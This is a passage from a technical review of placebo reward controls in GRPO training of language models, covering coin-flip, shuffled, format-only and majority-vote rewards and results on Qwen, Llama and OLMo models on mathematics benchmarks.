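where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The paper also proves a stronger result about the whole run. Imagine two runs with the same starting weights and the same random draws, but with a nonsensical answer key in the second. At the first step, both runs have the same prompts, rollouts and coin tosses, so they make the same update. They therefore enter the second step with identical weights, and the argument repeats. The final weights cannot depend on the answer key.

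The proof requires that no other decision in the run depends on correctness either. Researchers often break this condition by keeping the checkpoint with the best test score, stopping when accuracy levels off, or dropping prompts that the model always solves. The theorem covers a procedure once it is fixed, but if the settings were tuned on labelled results, correctness may already have influenced the choice of procedure. The paper's learning rate, for example, came from an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs.

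The paper also gives an upper bound on the information that selection can add. Choosing one of N finished runs adds at most log₂N bits, so picking the best of eight adds at most three. Even one bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one, so an experimenter should fix the final checkpoint in advance and report the average over all runs.

The score may still rise under a placebo reward, even though the model gets no feedback on correctness. The prompts still contain mathematical problems and instructions, and the model can change in useful ways while responding to them.

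### Equal steps can mean unequal training

A fair coin often gives the placebo arm more training than the treatment arm. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group produces an update only if it is mixed, meaning that it contains both values. For a group of G rollouts that each earn a reward with probability p, *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance of this as

$$m = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

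Take groups of eight and a model that solves each training problem 95% of the time. (All figures in this worked case are arithmetic, not measurements.) For the fair coin and the ground-truth reward respectively,

$$m_{\text{coin}} = 1 - 2(0.5)^8 \approx 0.992, \qquad m_{\text{truth}} = 1 - 0.05^8 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.337$$

Out of 100 prompts, the coin arm learns from about 99 and the ground-truth arm from about 34.

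The updates also differ in size. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a correct rollout's advantage is √(wrong/correct), where the two terms are the numbers of wrong and correct rollouts in its group. With groups of eight and a 95% solve rate, five out of six mixed groups contain seven correct rollouts and one wrong one. Each correct rollout then gets √(1/7) ≈ 0.38, and the wrong one gets −2.65. When a fair coin assigns the rewards, the most common split is four against four, which gives advantages of 1 and −1. Chen and colleagues derive the average absolute advantage under a fair coin, which is 0.93 for this group size, counting tied groups as zero. The same calculation for the ground-truth reward at a 95% solve rate gives 0.23, about a quarter as much.

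The two arms therefore differ in the amount of training as well as in information. If the coin arm ends up worse, the reason might be that it lacked information or that the extra training disturbed the model more. The mismatch also tends to grow during a successful experiment. A model that starts out solving half of its problems gets mixed groups equally often under either reward. As the ground-truth arm improves, more of its groups tie and its training slows, while the coin arm continues at the same pace. *SCOPE-RL* defines a convenient measure, the fraction of prompts whose rewards vary within the group, and experimenters should log it for every arm at every step.

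If every problem has a 95% solve rate, a biased coin that gives a reward 95% of the time matches both the frequency and the size of the real reward's updates. But real training sets mix easy and hard problems. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. The average reward is then 50%, so the coin that matches it is a fair one. That coin produces updates for 99% of groups, while the real reward still produces them for only 34%.

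### Shuffling within a group

A *within-group shuffle* grades the rollouts normally, then randomly permutes the eight rewards among them. Each group keeps the same set of rewards, so the number of mixed groups and the sizes of the advantages don't change. The shuffle does break the link between a reward and its response. Each rollout's expected reward becomes the group's average, so its expected advantage is zero whether it was right or wrong. This makes the shuffle the natural placebo for testing whether the model learned from knowing which responses were correct. It takes one extra line of code, with a fresh permutation for every group at every step.

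Rewards shuffled within a group still carry some information about correctness. If a group's rollouts are all right or all wrong, their rewards are still tied after the shuffle, and the group produces no update. The shuffled arm therefore trains only on problems that the model solves some of the time. The answer key determines which problems those are, so the no-information theorem does not cover this arm. In the worked case, two thirds of the groups are entirely correct and get no update under the shuffle, whereas a coin-flip reward would have given them random updates.

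Prompt selection of this kind can affect results. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it with ground-truth rewards in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. At each step, they drew 24 candidate prompts, predicted how often the model would solve each one, and trained on eight, mostly those with predictions nearest 50%. For the same number of generated tokens, accuracy was higher than with ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Choosing eight of the 24 at random did not reproduce the gains. Four other models showed no significant gain on the same problems. Nobody knows how large the effect would be with shuffled rewards, but a difference of a point or so between a shuffled arm and a coin arm could come from prompt selection alone.

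### Shuffling across the batch

A *batch shuffle* pools the rewards from all prompts and reassigns them at random. This keeps the overall share of ones but removes any link between the rewards and particular prompts or responses. It can therefore test whether the overall distribution of rewards is enough to drive progress. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) tests this on a generator that earns rewards for the programs it writes. Shuffling the rewards among programs in a batch worked much worse than using the real rewards, so their distribution alone was not enough.

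In GRPO, a batch shuffle has the same weakness as the biased coin, because mixing rewards from easy and hard problems produces too many mixed groups. An experimenter can avoid this by moving each group's whole list of eight rewards to a different prompt and permuting it there. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) makes a similar swap for another purpose, moving other models' reward lists between prompts before calculating a shared baseline.

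The table compares these options for groups of eight in two hypothetical training sets. In the uniform set, the model solves each problem 95% of the time. In the mixed set, it solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time.

| Reward | Groups with an update, uniform set | Groups with an update, mixed set | Where correctness still enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 34% | 34% | Which responses gain probability, and which prompts produce updates |
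| Fair coin | 99% | 99% | Nowhere |
| Coin with the batch's average reward | 34% | 99% | The average reward |
| Batch shuffle | about 34% | about 99% | The average reward |
| Within-group shuffle | 34% | 34% | Which prompts produce updates, and how large they are |
| Reward lists moved to other prompts, then permuted | 34% | 34% | How many groups are mixed, and how evenly they split |

### Keeping the match as the arms drift apart

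These percentages hold when both arms have the same solve rate. A shuffled arm's rewards come from its own rollouts, so once the ground-truth arm improves and the shuffled arm does not, their update frequencies diverge again. *Yoking* prevents this by giving the placebo arm the same rewards that the treatment arm received.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) borrows the design from experiments on animal learning. Two copies of Qwen3-0.6B played a simple game with two answers per round. One copy usually earned a reward for a particular pair of answers, and the other received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. For mathematics training, an experimenter could record the reward lists from a ground-truth run and replay them, step by step, on different prompts in the placebo run.

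Yoking equalises rewards but not behaviour. The first copies in Schulz's experiment gave the rewarded pair of answers in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, while their twins gave it in 634, so the copies had practised different answers. A second experiment removed this difference by using answers written in advance. Both copies trained on the same eight rounds per update, and each was rewarded for exactly two of them. One copy was always rewarded for the two rounds containing the target answers, and its twin for two rounds picked without regard to the answers. An equivalent experiment in mathematics would train both arms on one stored set of rollouts, but it would then test learning from fixed data instead of ordinary reinforcement learning.

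Schulz also included copies that received no reward and trained only on a supervised exercise that all the arms shared. Comparing the other arms with these copies shows whether a gap between treatment and placebo arose because the treatment helped or because the placebo did harm. Schulz measured how fast the copies later learned a new task. The yoked copies did about as well as the no-reward copies (0.56 points better, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 1.50), while the copies that controlled their rewards did 3.81 points better. This suggests that most of the gap between the yoked copies and those that controlled their rewards arose because the treatment helped.

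Shuffled labels can also match the real ones by chance. This hardly matters when the experimenter reshuffles at every step, but it can matter when they shuffle a small data set only once. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), which trains models on another model's two-way choices, uses a stricter control, constraining the new labels so that exactly half disagree with the originals.

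### Rewards for format

Random and shuffled rewards remove both the incentive to be correct and the incentive to use the right format. A *format-only reward* restores only the format incentive. Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any response with at least one non-empty answer box, whatever it contained. Comparing the results with those from the ground-truth reward shows how much rewarding correctness adds beyond rewarding format.

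Format can make up a surprisingly large part of a correctness reward. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) gives a formula for the share of the reward's variance that is tied to correct answers. If a response has the right format with probability p_f and a correct answer with probability p_c, and the two are independent, the share is

$$\frac{1 - p_c}{1 - p_f\,p_c}$$

If a model finds the right answer 80% of the time but boxes its answer only 30% of the time, about 26% (0.2/0.76) of its unrewarded responses have a wrong answer. The rest are correct but unboxed, so the ground-truth reward would at first teach the model mostly to use boxes. If the model boxed 99% of its answers, the share with a wrong answer would be 96%.

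The model in a format-only arm soon has little left to learn. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, the format reward reached its maximum early and contributed little after the warm-up phase. Once 99.5% of rollouts have the right format, only about 4% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong formats, and the arm is nearly a null arm. Its score then measures the effect of learning the format, but the arm no longer controls for continued updates. A separate arm that shuffles rewards within each group can control for them.

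The checker also determines how much the ground-truth reward depends on format. Singh and colleagues' default checker accepted the last number in a response if there was no box, and over time their models stopped boxing answers. Accepting only boxed answers stopped this drift without lowering accuracy. Changing the checker between arms would therefore confound a comparison of rewards.

### Majority votes and wrong labels

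A *majority-vote reward* replaces the answer key with the model's own most common answers. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the model before training and stored the most common answer as the label. During training, a rollout earned a reward for matching that label. Many of the labels are correct, so this control is a weaker version of the treatment rather than a true placebo. It keeps the format requirement and a fixed target for each question, and removes only the corrections that an external answer key would supply. It therefore tests whether those corrections were necessary.

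The *incorrect-label reward* is a majority-vote reward restricted to questions on which the model's majority answer is wrong. It goes to rollouts that match that wrong answer, which keeps the format requirement and a plausible, consistent target. If the score still rises, the target did not need to be correct. However, this arm also trains on a different and probably harder set of questions, so a matched comparison needs a ground-truth arm trained on the same subset.

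Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones is a different control. This reward is 1 minus the real one, so it carries the same information about correctness with the direction reversed. It therefore can't show that the information is unnecessary. It can show that the direction matters, as it did in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, where reversing the reward made the result worse than a randomly initialised model.

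### Noise of matched variance

Some training methods add a continuous signal to the main reward, such as a judge's score or a bonus for each intermediate step. A coin toss imitates such a signal poorly. *Matched-variance noise* replaces the signal with random numbers that have the same variance but that the policy can't influence. One arm in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* uses this control. It tests whether an effect depends on the signal's content or the policy's ability to exploit it, or whether added variation alone can produce the effect.

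The placebo reward's variance has to match the real reward's within each group. When a reward is used alone, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels its scale, so multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing. When noise is added to a correctness reward, its scale matters in groups with both correct and incorrect answers. In tied groups, where every rollout has the same correctness reward, the noise is the only variation, and the division scales it to unit variance however small it was. At a 95% solve rate, 66% of groups of eight are tied, so adding even a tiny amount of noise to every rollout's reward would almost triple the number of groups that produce an update.

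When a reward signal gives separate credit to each step of a solution, the experimenter can shuffle the credits among the steps of one response. This keeps the values but removes the information about which credit belonged to which step. Singh and colleagues used such a shuffle to check a test of whether a step-by-step reward pushes the model towards higher accuracy. The push from the real reward had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with a reference direction, while the push from the shuffled reward had a similarity of about zero.

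### Matching compute, distance and length

Two arms with the same number of updates can still differ in how much compute they use, how much they change the model, and how long the model's outputs are. Whether to equalise these depends on the research question.

Experiments that test whether the information in a reward matters should normally give each arm the same number of updates and rollouts, while those that test whether a method is worth using should give each arm the same compute. Singh and colleagues examined a reward that scores each step of a solution by sampling several continuations from it. The continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, so a budget that allowed 584 ordinary GRPO updates allowed only 50 with this reward. The reward led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after equal numbers of updates, but trailed it by 14.3 points with equal tokens and by 7.8 points with equal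 training time.

The baseline also needs equal tuning. In the same study, doubling ordinary GRPO's learning rate on Qwen3-0.6B raised its accuracy by about as much as prompt selection had. *Probe with Participation Trophies* has a smaller mismatch. Its random-reward arms use a coefficient of 0.01 on the reference term, while its ground-truth arms use zero, so the difference between them does not come purely from the reward.

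Researchers usually measure how far a model has moved by the KL divergence between its current and starting policies on a fixed set of prompts. Runs with the same number of training steps can move different distances. When Singh and colleagues gave their step-by-step reward a high weight, the model's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times that of low-weight runs, although response lengths stayed within 1%. Experimenters can match distance by saving frequent checkpoints and comparing arms at the same KL divergence.

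Researchers can match response length in a similar way, or test its effect directly with a reward that depends only on length. For example, a rollout could earn a reward when its length is close to the treatment arm's average at the same step. If the length-only arm gains as much as the treatment arm, the change in length is enough to explain the treatment's gain.

Comparisons at equal distance or length need care because the reward itself can change both. If correct feedback helps by teaching the model to check its work, the responses will get longer, and matching length will remove part of the benefit the experiment is meant to measure. The comparison at equal updates should therefore come first, with the others as follow-ups.

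### The smallest control for each hypothesis

Few experiments need every arm described here. The usual claim is that a model learned from feedback on which responses were correct. The best single placebo for testing it is to shuffle the real rewards within each prompt's group of responses, because this changes little besides which responses are rewarded. Testing a claim that no feedback on correctness was needed requires rewards assigned by coin flip, since shuffled rewards still depend on how many responses were correct.

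| Hypothesis about the gain | Smallest sufficient control |
|---|---|
| The procedure changes the model without any reward | Null reward, compared with the untrained model |
| Updates without correctness feedback are enough | Random reward, with checkpoints and stopping fixed in advance, compared with a null reward |
| Knowing which responses were correct matters | Within-group shuffle, compared with ground truth |
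| The choice of prompts to train on matters | Within-group shuffle, compared with reward lists moved to other prompts |
| The model only learned the answer format | Format-only reward, compared with ground truth under the same checker |
| An external answer key adds something to the model's own consensus | Majority-vote reward, compared with ground truth |
| Any consistent, plausible target would do | Incorrect-label reward, compared with ground truth on the same questions |
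| An added continuous signal works through its content | Noise with the same variance within groups, compared with the real signal |
| Extra computation explains the gain | Baseline with the same tokens and training time, and equally careful tuning |
| One arm simply moved further from the start | The same arms at equal KL divergence |
| A change in response length explains the gain | Reward for length alone, compared with ground truth |

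## What placebo rewards did in mathematics experiments

Shao and colleagues trained ten open models with the ground-truth reward and four replacements for it: majority-vote, format-only, incorrect-label and random rewards. Their paper appeared in June 2025, and they revised it in February 2026 for ICML, a machine learning conference. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in the headline result, every replacement produced a large gain. On most models from other developers, the replacements had little effect or reduced performance.

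### Five rewards on one model

The prompts came from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems with reference answers. At each step the policy generated 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems, and the optimiser made eight updates on the resulting 1,024 rollouts, with ε = 0.2. There was no KL penalty and no entropy bonus. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and after 300 steps it had reached these scores:

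| Reward | Gain (points) | Final score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| Incorrect label | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Format only | 13.8 | 63.2 |

The two-point difference between the ground-truth and majority-vote arms is within the noise of a 500-question test, so there is little evidence that the answer key's corrections mattered on this model. The format-only arm showed no gain over the standardised starting score of 64.3% that Chandak and colleagues cite.

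The order of the placebos is also unstable, so it would be unwise to read much into which one "works better". At step 150, the format-only arm was at 71.4% and the random arm at 65.0%, but by step 300 the random arm was ahead. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects newsletter post by co-author Nathan Lambert, gives earlier figures of +19.8 for format-only and +15.8 for random.

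The harder tests separated the rewards more clearly. On AIME 2024, the ground-truth reward gained 15.3 points, and the format-only, incorrect-label and random rewards each gained about 10. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all ten models, the ground-truth reward gained clearly more than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With 30 questions and eight responses to each, changes of that size are hard to distinguish from zero. Shao and colleagues suspect that the newer questions are less similar to what Qwen saw in pre-training, which would leave less for a placebo to bring out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examines the related suspicion that Qwen had seen the older questions themselves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, still describes the explanation as unresolved.

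### The same rewards on other models

The other nine models were the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four Llama models from Meta and two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. Models from the same family mostly behaved alike. Both general-purpose Qwen models improved clearly under every non-random reward, including the one given for wrong answers. Both OLMo models changed little under the spurious rewards and improved significantly only with ground truth. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved when the reward carried some information about correctness, as the ground-truth and majority-vote rewards do. Size also mattered, as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 steps before random rewards helped it.

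OLMo2-7B's flat results under placebo rewards are informative because the model did improve with the ground-truth reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained with reinforcement learning, barely improved under any reward tested, including ground truth, so a flat placebo result on that model would not be evidence about placebos.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of main pre-training and one from shortly into mid-training, a later stage with more curated and task-focused text. Both were trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs of 500 updates per condition, and were then tested on synthetic arithmetic problems. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the later one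 gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. One or two runs with little gain therefore can't establish that random rewards don't work on OLMo. The experiment also shows that the response to a placebo can change within a single model's pre-training, so model family is a rather crude label for whatever causes the difference.

Shao and colleagues then tested two published methods on all ten models. *Test-time reinforcement learning* trains on the unlabelled test questions and rewards agreement with the policy's current majority answer. *One-example reinforcement learning* trains on a single problem with a correct label. Both methods improved Qwen models about as much as the ground-truth reward did and, with few exceptions, produced no gain in the other models.

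This was not an entirely fair test of either method, and some of the failures on Llama and OLMo may be due to poor tuning. For test-time training, the team kept the original settings without retuning them for new models. For the one-example method, it left out an entropy term from the original recipe and used the same training example for every model, although the method's inventors had suggested that different models may need different examples. The team's run of Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while the inventors' released checkpoint scored 71.2% in the team's evaluation.

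*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that model families also differed under majority-vote rewards. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted longer, but by step 200 its rewards had almost stopped matching the true answers. In both families, a version with more fine-tuning held up better than the base model, so a model's earlier training matters as well as its family.

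### What the format-only arm isolates

A reward for boxed answers seems to measure how much a model gains from boxing its answers, and the arithmetic appears to fit. Under Qwen's default prompt, the grader could extract an answer from 78.9% of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses. If the remaining responses were correct as often as these, making them all readable would add about 13 points, close to the 13.8-point gain from the format-only reward.

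That agreement is probably a coincidence. The gain at step 150 was 22 points, too large for readability to explain easily. The meaningless placeholder prompt raised the untrained model to 68.8% even though only 84.1% of its answers were extractable, so the prompt must have changed more than the format. Shao and colleagues examined the responses and found that the format-only reward had also changed how the model solved problems.

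Before any reinforcement learning, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output and used that in its answer. Shao and colleagues call this *code reasoning*. For example, to find the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program and correctly gave its output as 10.816653826391969. Whether the model used code depended on how a question was worded. It still mostly used code when the researchers changed the numbers in a question about number bases, but it switched to words when they retold the question as a story about counting objects.

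Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Under the format-only and incorrect-label rewards, the share of answers with code reached about 90% within 15 steps. Under random rewards, it rose more slowly, eventually reaching 95.6%. Under ground-truth rewards, it also rose quickly, then declined as the model got better at solving problems in words.

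Shao and colleagues sorted the 500 questions by the model's strategy before training and after 150 steps. Their subset sizes and accuracies give the number of additional correct answers in each group:

| Strategy before → after | Format only: questions / extra correct | Random: questions / extra correct | Ground truth: questions / extra correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code → code | 314 / +21 | 268 / −9 | 165 / +14 |
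| Code → words | 11 / −2 | 57 / +7 | 160 / +32 |
| Words → code | 152 / +83 | 142 / +64 | 72 / +36 |
| Words → words | 23 / +8 | 33 / +16 | 103 / +62 |
| All | 500 / +110 | 500 / +78 | 500 / +144 |

In the random arm, 64 of the 78 extra correct answers came from questions on which the model had switched to code. In the ground-truth arm, only a quarter of the improvement came from switches to code, and the largest part came from questions that the model answered in words both times. Averaged over the rewards, switching from words to code accounted for 58.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain. Two arms can therefore show similar gains for different reasons, and comparing only their final scores would not reveal the difference.

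By contrast, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its answers but was less accurate with it, scoring 39.9% with code and 61.5% in words. Questions on which it switched from code to words accounted for 93.9% of its average gain. The same rewards pushed the two models in opposite directions, each towards the strategy it was already better at.

Sorting questions by what the model did after training is only suggestive, because a switch to code may accompany some other change that does the real work. Shao and colleagues therefore intervened on code directly:

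- **A prompt that forces code.** The Python prompt that had raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points lowered Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4, as its poor record with code would predict.
- **A reward for code.** Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to more than 99% code within 20 steps. The Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much from this as from the prompt, while the other models gained little.
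- **A ban on code.** A compound reward paid out only if a response met the original condition and did not contain "python". The format-only reward then stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect-label reward still gave its full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller one on AMC and AIME. The ground-truth reward still worked.

The code ban provides good evidence that the format-only gain came through code, but it doesn't isolate that effect. Besides stopping code use from rising, it pushes the model away from a strategy that was working well, and the resulting loss could mask a real benefit from boxing. The incorrect-label arm kept its gain under the same ban, so code can't fully explain that reward's effect. A reward for avoiding repetition also raised the Qwen2.5-Math models' scores and did little for the others, which suggests that at least one other habit plays a similar role. OLMo2-7B-SFT,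 which used code constantly and badly, gained 8.9 points from the format-only reward when code was banned but got worse without the ban.

The format-only arm therefore isolates every effect of rewarding boxes, including changes in problem-solving. Regrading the existing responses is a better way to measure how much of a gain comes only from the grader extracting more answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) does this for multiple-choice questions outside the training domain. Its base models usually stated the answer in the text, which the standard grader did not check, and the trained models usually put it in a box. When one extractor read both forms from the base and trained models, 20.8 points of a 30.6-point gain disappeared. The other 9.8 points reflected better answers.

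### What remains after closing the shortcuts

The habits behind these gains can be very simple. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a model without reinforcement learning begin its answers with "Alright" and recovered 35% of the gain from that training. When they used the trained model's token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top choices differed, they recovered 90.5%. So a good part of the gain comes from how an answer starts, but more of it comes from scattered choices later on.

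Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, tried to separate released habits from further learning. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on MATH using a template with an empty "thinking" section, which discourages the model from reasoning at length. With ground-truth rewards, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 70.4% in 40 steps, averaged over three seeds, and responses became at least four times as long.

The researchers used the untrained model's own responses, without answers or rewards, to estimate six directions in which small changes to the weights alter its output most. Keeping only the part of the trained model's weight change that lay in those directions reproduced 15.7 of the 26.4 points, about 60%, and nearly all of the extra length. Shifting the untrained model's weights once along the strongest direction added 13.8 points without reinforcement learning, although the researchers used a trained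 checkpoint to decide how far to shift. Shifts of the same size in random directions changed accuracy by only about a point.

The rest of the weight change added 8.3 to 11.7 points of accuracy to the six-direction part. As a placebo, Lin and colleagues replaced this remainder with the corresponding part of a run on shuffled rewards, and accuracy fell 4.7 to 7.2 points below that of the six-direction part alone. The remainder's benefit therefore depended on the real rewards and could not be explained by further movement of the weights alone.

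Three more controls closed particular shortcuts for the untrained and trained models alike:

| Shortcut removed | Test | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template that discourages reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B on MATH with its normal thinking template | 71.4 | 77.4 | 6.0 |
| Missing answer boxes | Qwen3-0.6B on MATH, answers of at most 32 tokens, with boxing almost guaranteed | 8.1–8.3 | 13.8–13.9 | 5.5–5.8 |
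| Written working | Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, answering with a number only | 17.7 | 27.4 | 9.7 |

The template control gave the most striking result, as letting the untrained model think raised its score to 71.4%, about what it had reached after 40 steps of reinforcement learning under the restrictive template. The gain from training shrank from 26 points to 6, even though the trained model in this comparison had received 100 steps. In the short-answer test, the untrained model scored 3.6% without help boxing its answers, and the trained model scored 13.8%. Format accounted for nearly half of that difference.

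Gains of 5.5 to 9.7 points nonetheless remained under these controls, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning only reveals existing habits. The first two comparisons used one training seed each, so the exact size of their gains is uncertain. The gains also do not show that the model acquired wholly new abilities. With its normal template and 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved about as many of the harder MATH problems as the trained one. Training mostly made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already sometimes solve.

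Lin and colleagues also offer an explanation for the gap between Qwen and Llama. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the most sensitive direction controls whether answers are boxed, while in Qwen3-0.6B it controls the length of the reasoning. Llama soon learned to box 99.8% of its answers during reinforcement learning, and its accuracy then stalled near 30%. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions behaved more like Qwen, gaining 8.35 points from a shift towards longer reasoning. This suggests that the gap comes from learned habits rather than architecture, though the second Llama model was also eight times as large.

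### How well the model already handles the task

If placebos bring out existing abilities, they should work wherever the model has suitable abilities, and not only for Qwen on mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mirage or Method?* by training two models on both mathematics and logic tasks. They used pass@k to measure how well each model could do a task before reinforcement learning, and called this *model-task alignment*, which is unrelated to alignment in the safety sense. Training used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets token probabilities rise slightly further than they fall. The logic tasks included Operation, a set of puzzles that define new arithmetic symbols, and SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles that both models found very hard.

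| Model and test | Untrained (%) | Ground truth (%) | Random (%) | Incorrect label (%) | Format only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
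| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Llama lost points on mathematics under every placebo but gained 8 to 10 points on Operation, a task it was already good at, so gains from placebo rewards are evidently not limited to Qwen. They also don't require contamination, since neither model could complete the Operation questions from memory. On SynLogic, real rewards produced large gains and most placebos produced none.

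Published shortcuts followed a similar pattern. Training on one example raised Qwen's MATH-500 score to between 58.7% and 65.2%, compared with 71.0% after training on the full data. Llama's score stayed within about two points of where it started. A randomly chosen example did about as well as one picked by the original selection method.

Model-task alignment is a helpful guide, but some results do not fit it. Random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points, where Wu and colleagues would predict no gain. On a set of counterfactual puzzles, the placebos changed Llama's score by −3.2 to +0.8 points, perhaps because it started at 86.4% and had little room to improve. Test-time training raised Llama's MATH-500 score by 8.7 points, more than the ground-truth reward did, although that combination counts as poorly aligned. Qwen's MATH-500 scores also have the familiar baseline problem,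 because all three placebo arms finished below the 64.6% that the untrained model gets in the standardised evaluation. These placebos may only have recovered performance that the test setup had lowered.

In the table, ground-truth training raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 30.2 points and Llama's by 6.1, but its advantage over random rewards was similar for the two models, at 13.5 points for Qwen and 11.8 for Llama. Most of the difference between the families therefore comes from effects of training that don't depend on information about correctness. Part of Llama's 11.8 points reflects harm done by the random rewards, so the figure doesn't measure how much Llama learned. The comparison still suggests that the information in the reward helped both models.

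### What a result on one model family can support

Rewards assigned at random have raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by slightly more than 20 points. If a paper reports a 20-point gain from a new reward on the same model and benchmark, the result supports the claim that the training procedure raises this model's score in this test setup, but not that the content of the reward was responsible. Shao and colleagues warn in their revised abstract that gains of this size need not "reflect genuine capability improvements".

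If a new reward beats a matched placebo on the same model by more than the variation between runs, the reward's information helped that model. Adding a second model family without a placebo tests whether the gain generalises, so neither control can replace the other. In the conference version of their paper, Shao and colleagues recommend both.

The second model family should differ from the first in its pre-training data and behavior. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were pre-trained on the same data and responded to the rewards in similar ways, so success on both is closer to one confirmation than two. It makes more sense to choose models that behave differently, such as one that benefits from writing code and one that never writes it, and to report how often each behavior occurs before and after training. Every family also needs a ground-truth arm and its own tuning. Otherwise, a failure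 on Llama could mean that the method depends on Qwen's behavior, that the settings suit only Qwen, or that the model had no room to improve.

These results don't show that reinforcement learning only brings out what a model can already do. Ground-truth rewards beat the random and format-only placebos in every row of the table from Wu and colleagues. For both models, the lead over random rewards was widest on SynLogic, where the untrained models solved almost nothing. Most of these experiments used small models and at most a few hundred training steps. In his post on Interconnects, Lambert argued that leading laboratories were already spending far more on reinforcement learning than academic groups, and he expected training at that scale to teach models new behaviour.

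## Why random rewards can change a model's score

Training with coin tosses as rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by about 20 points, even though a coin toss carries no information about which responses are correct. Averaged over all possible coin tosses, GRPO's updates cancel out exactly, so a gain must come from something that breaks the cancellation, from luck, or from the way a model's score responds to updates in random directions. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but none fits every experiment.

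### The average update is zero

Let Sᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout i, which is the direction in which the weights must move to make that rollout more probable. As long as the policy hasn't changed since it generated the rollouts, clipping has no effect, and GRPO's update for one prompt points along

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i S_i$$

Hold the rollouts fixed, so that only the coin tosses vary. Every rollout has the same chance of a reward, so every advantage has the same expected value. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so that shared value must be zero, and

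$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathbb{E}[A_i]\, S_i = 0$$

If a fair coin decides each reward, the advantages cancel on average. The rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 are exactly as likely as 0, 1, 1, 1, and the second set turns advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 into −1.73 and 0.58. The advantages also cancel on average with a biased coin, whether or not they are divided by the group's standard deviation.

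Individual updates are not zero, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* derives their spread, which for a fair coin is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(g) = \frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,F$$

Here F is the Fisher matrix, which is large in directions where a small change to the weights alters the policy a lot. A run with random rewards is therefore a random walk that moves the weights furthest in the directions to which the policy is most sensitive. Smaller groups increase the variance of this walk. By this formula, the variance with groups of four is 1.76 times the variance with groups of eight.

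A random walk through the weights can still change the average score, because the score doesn't rise and fall in proportion to the weights. For any smooth measure f of the model's behaviour and a small step size η, the same paper gives

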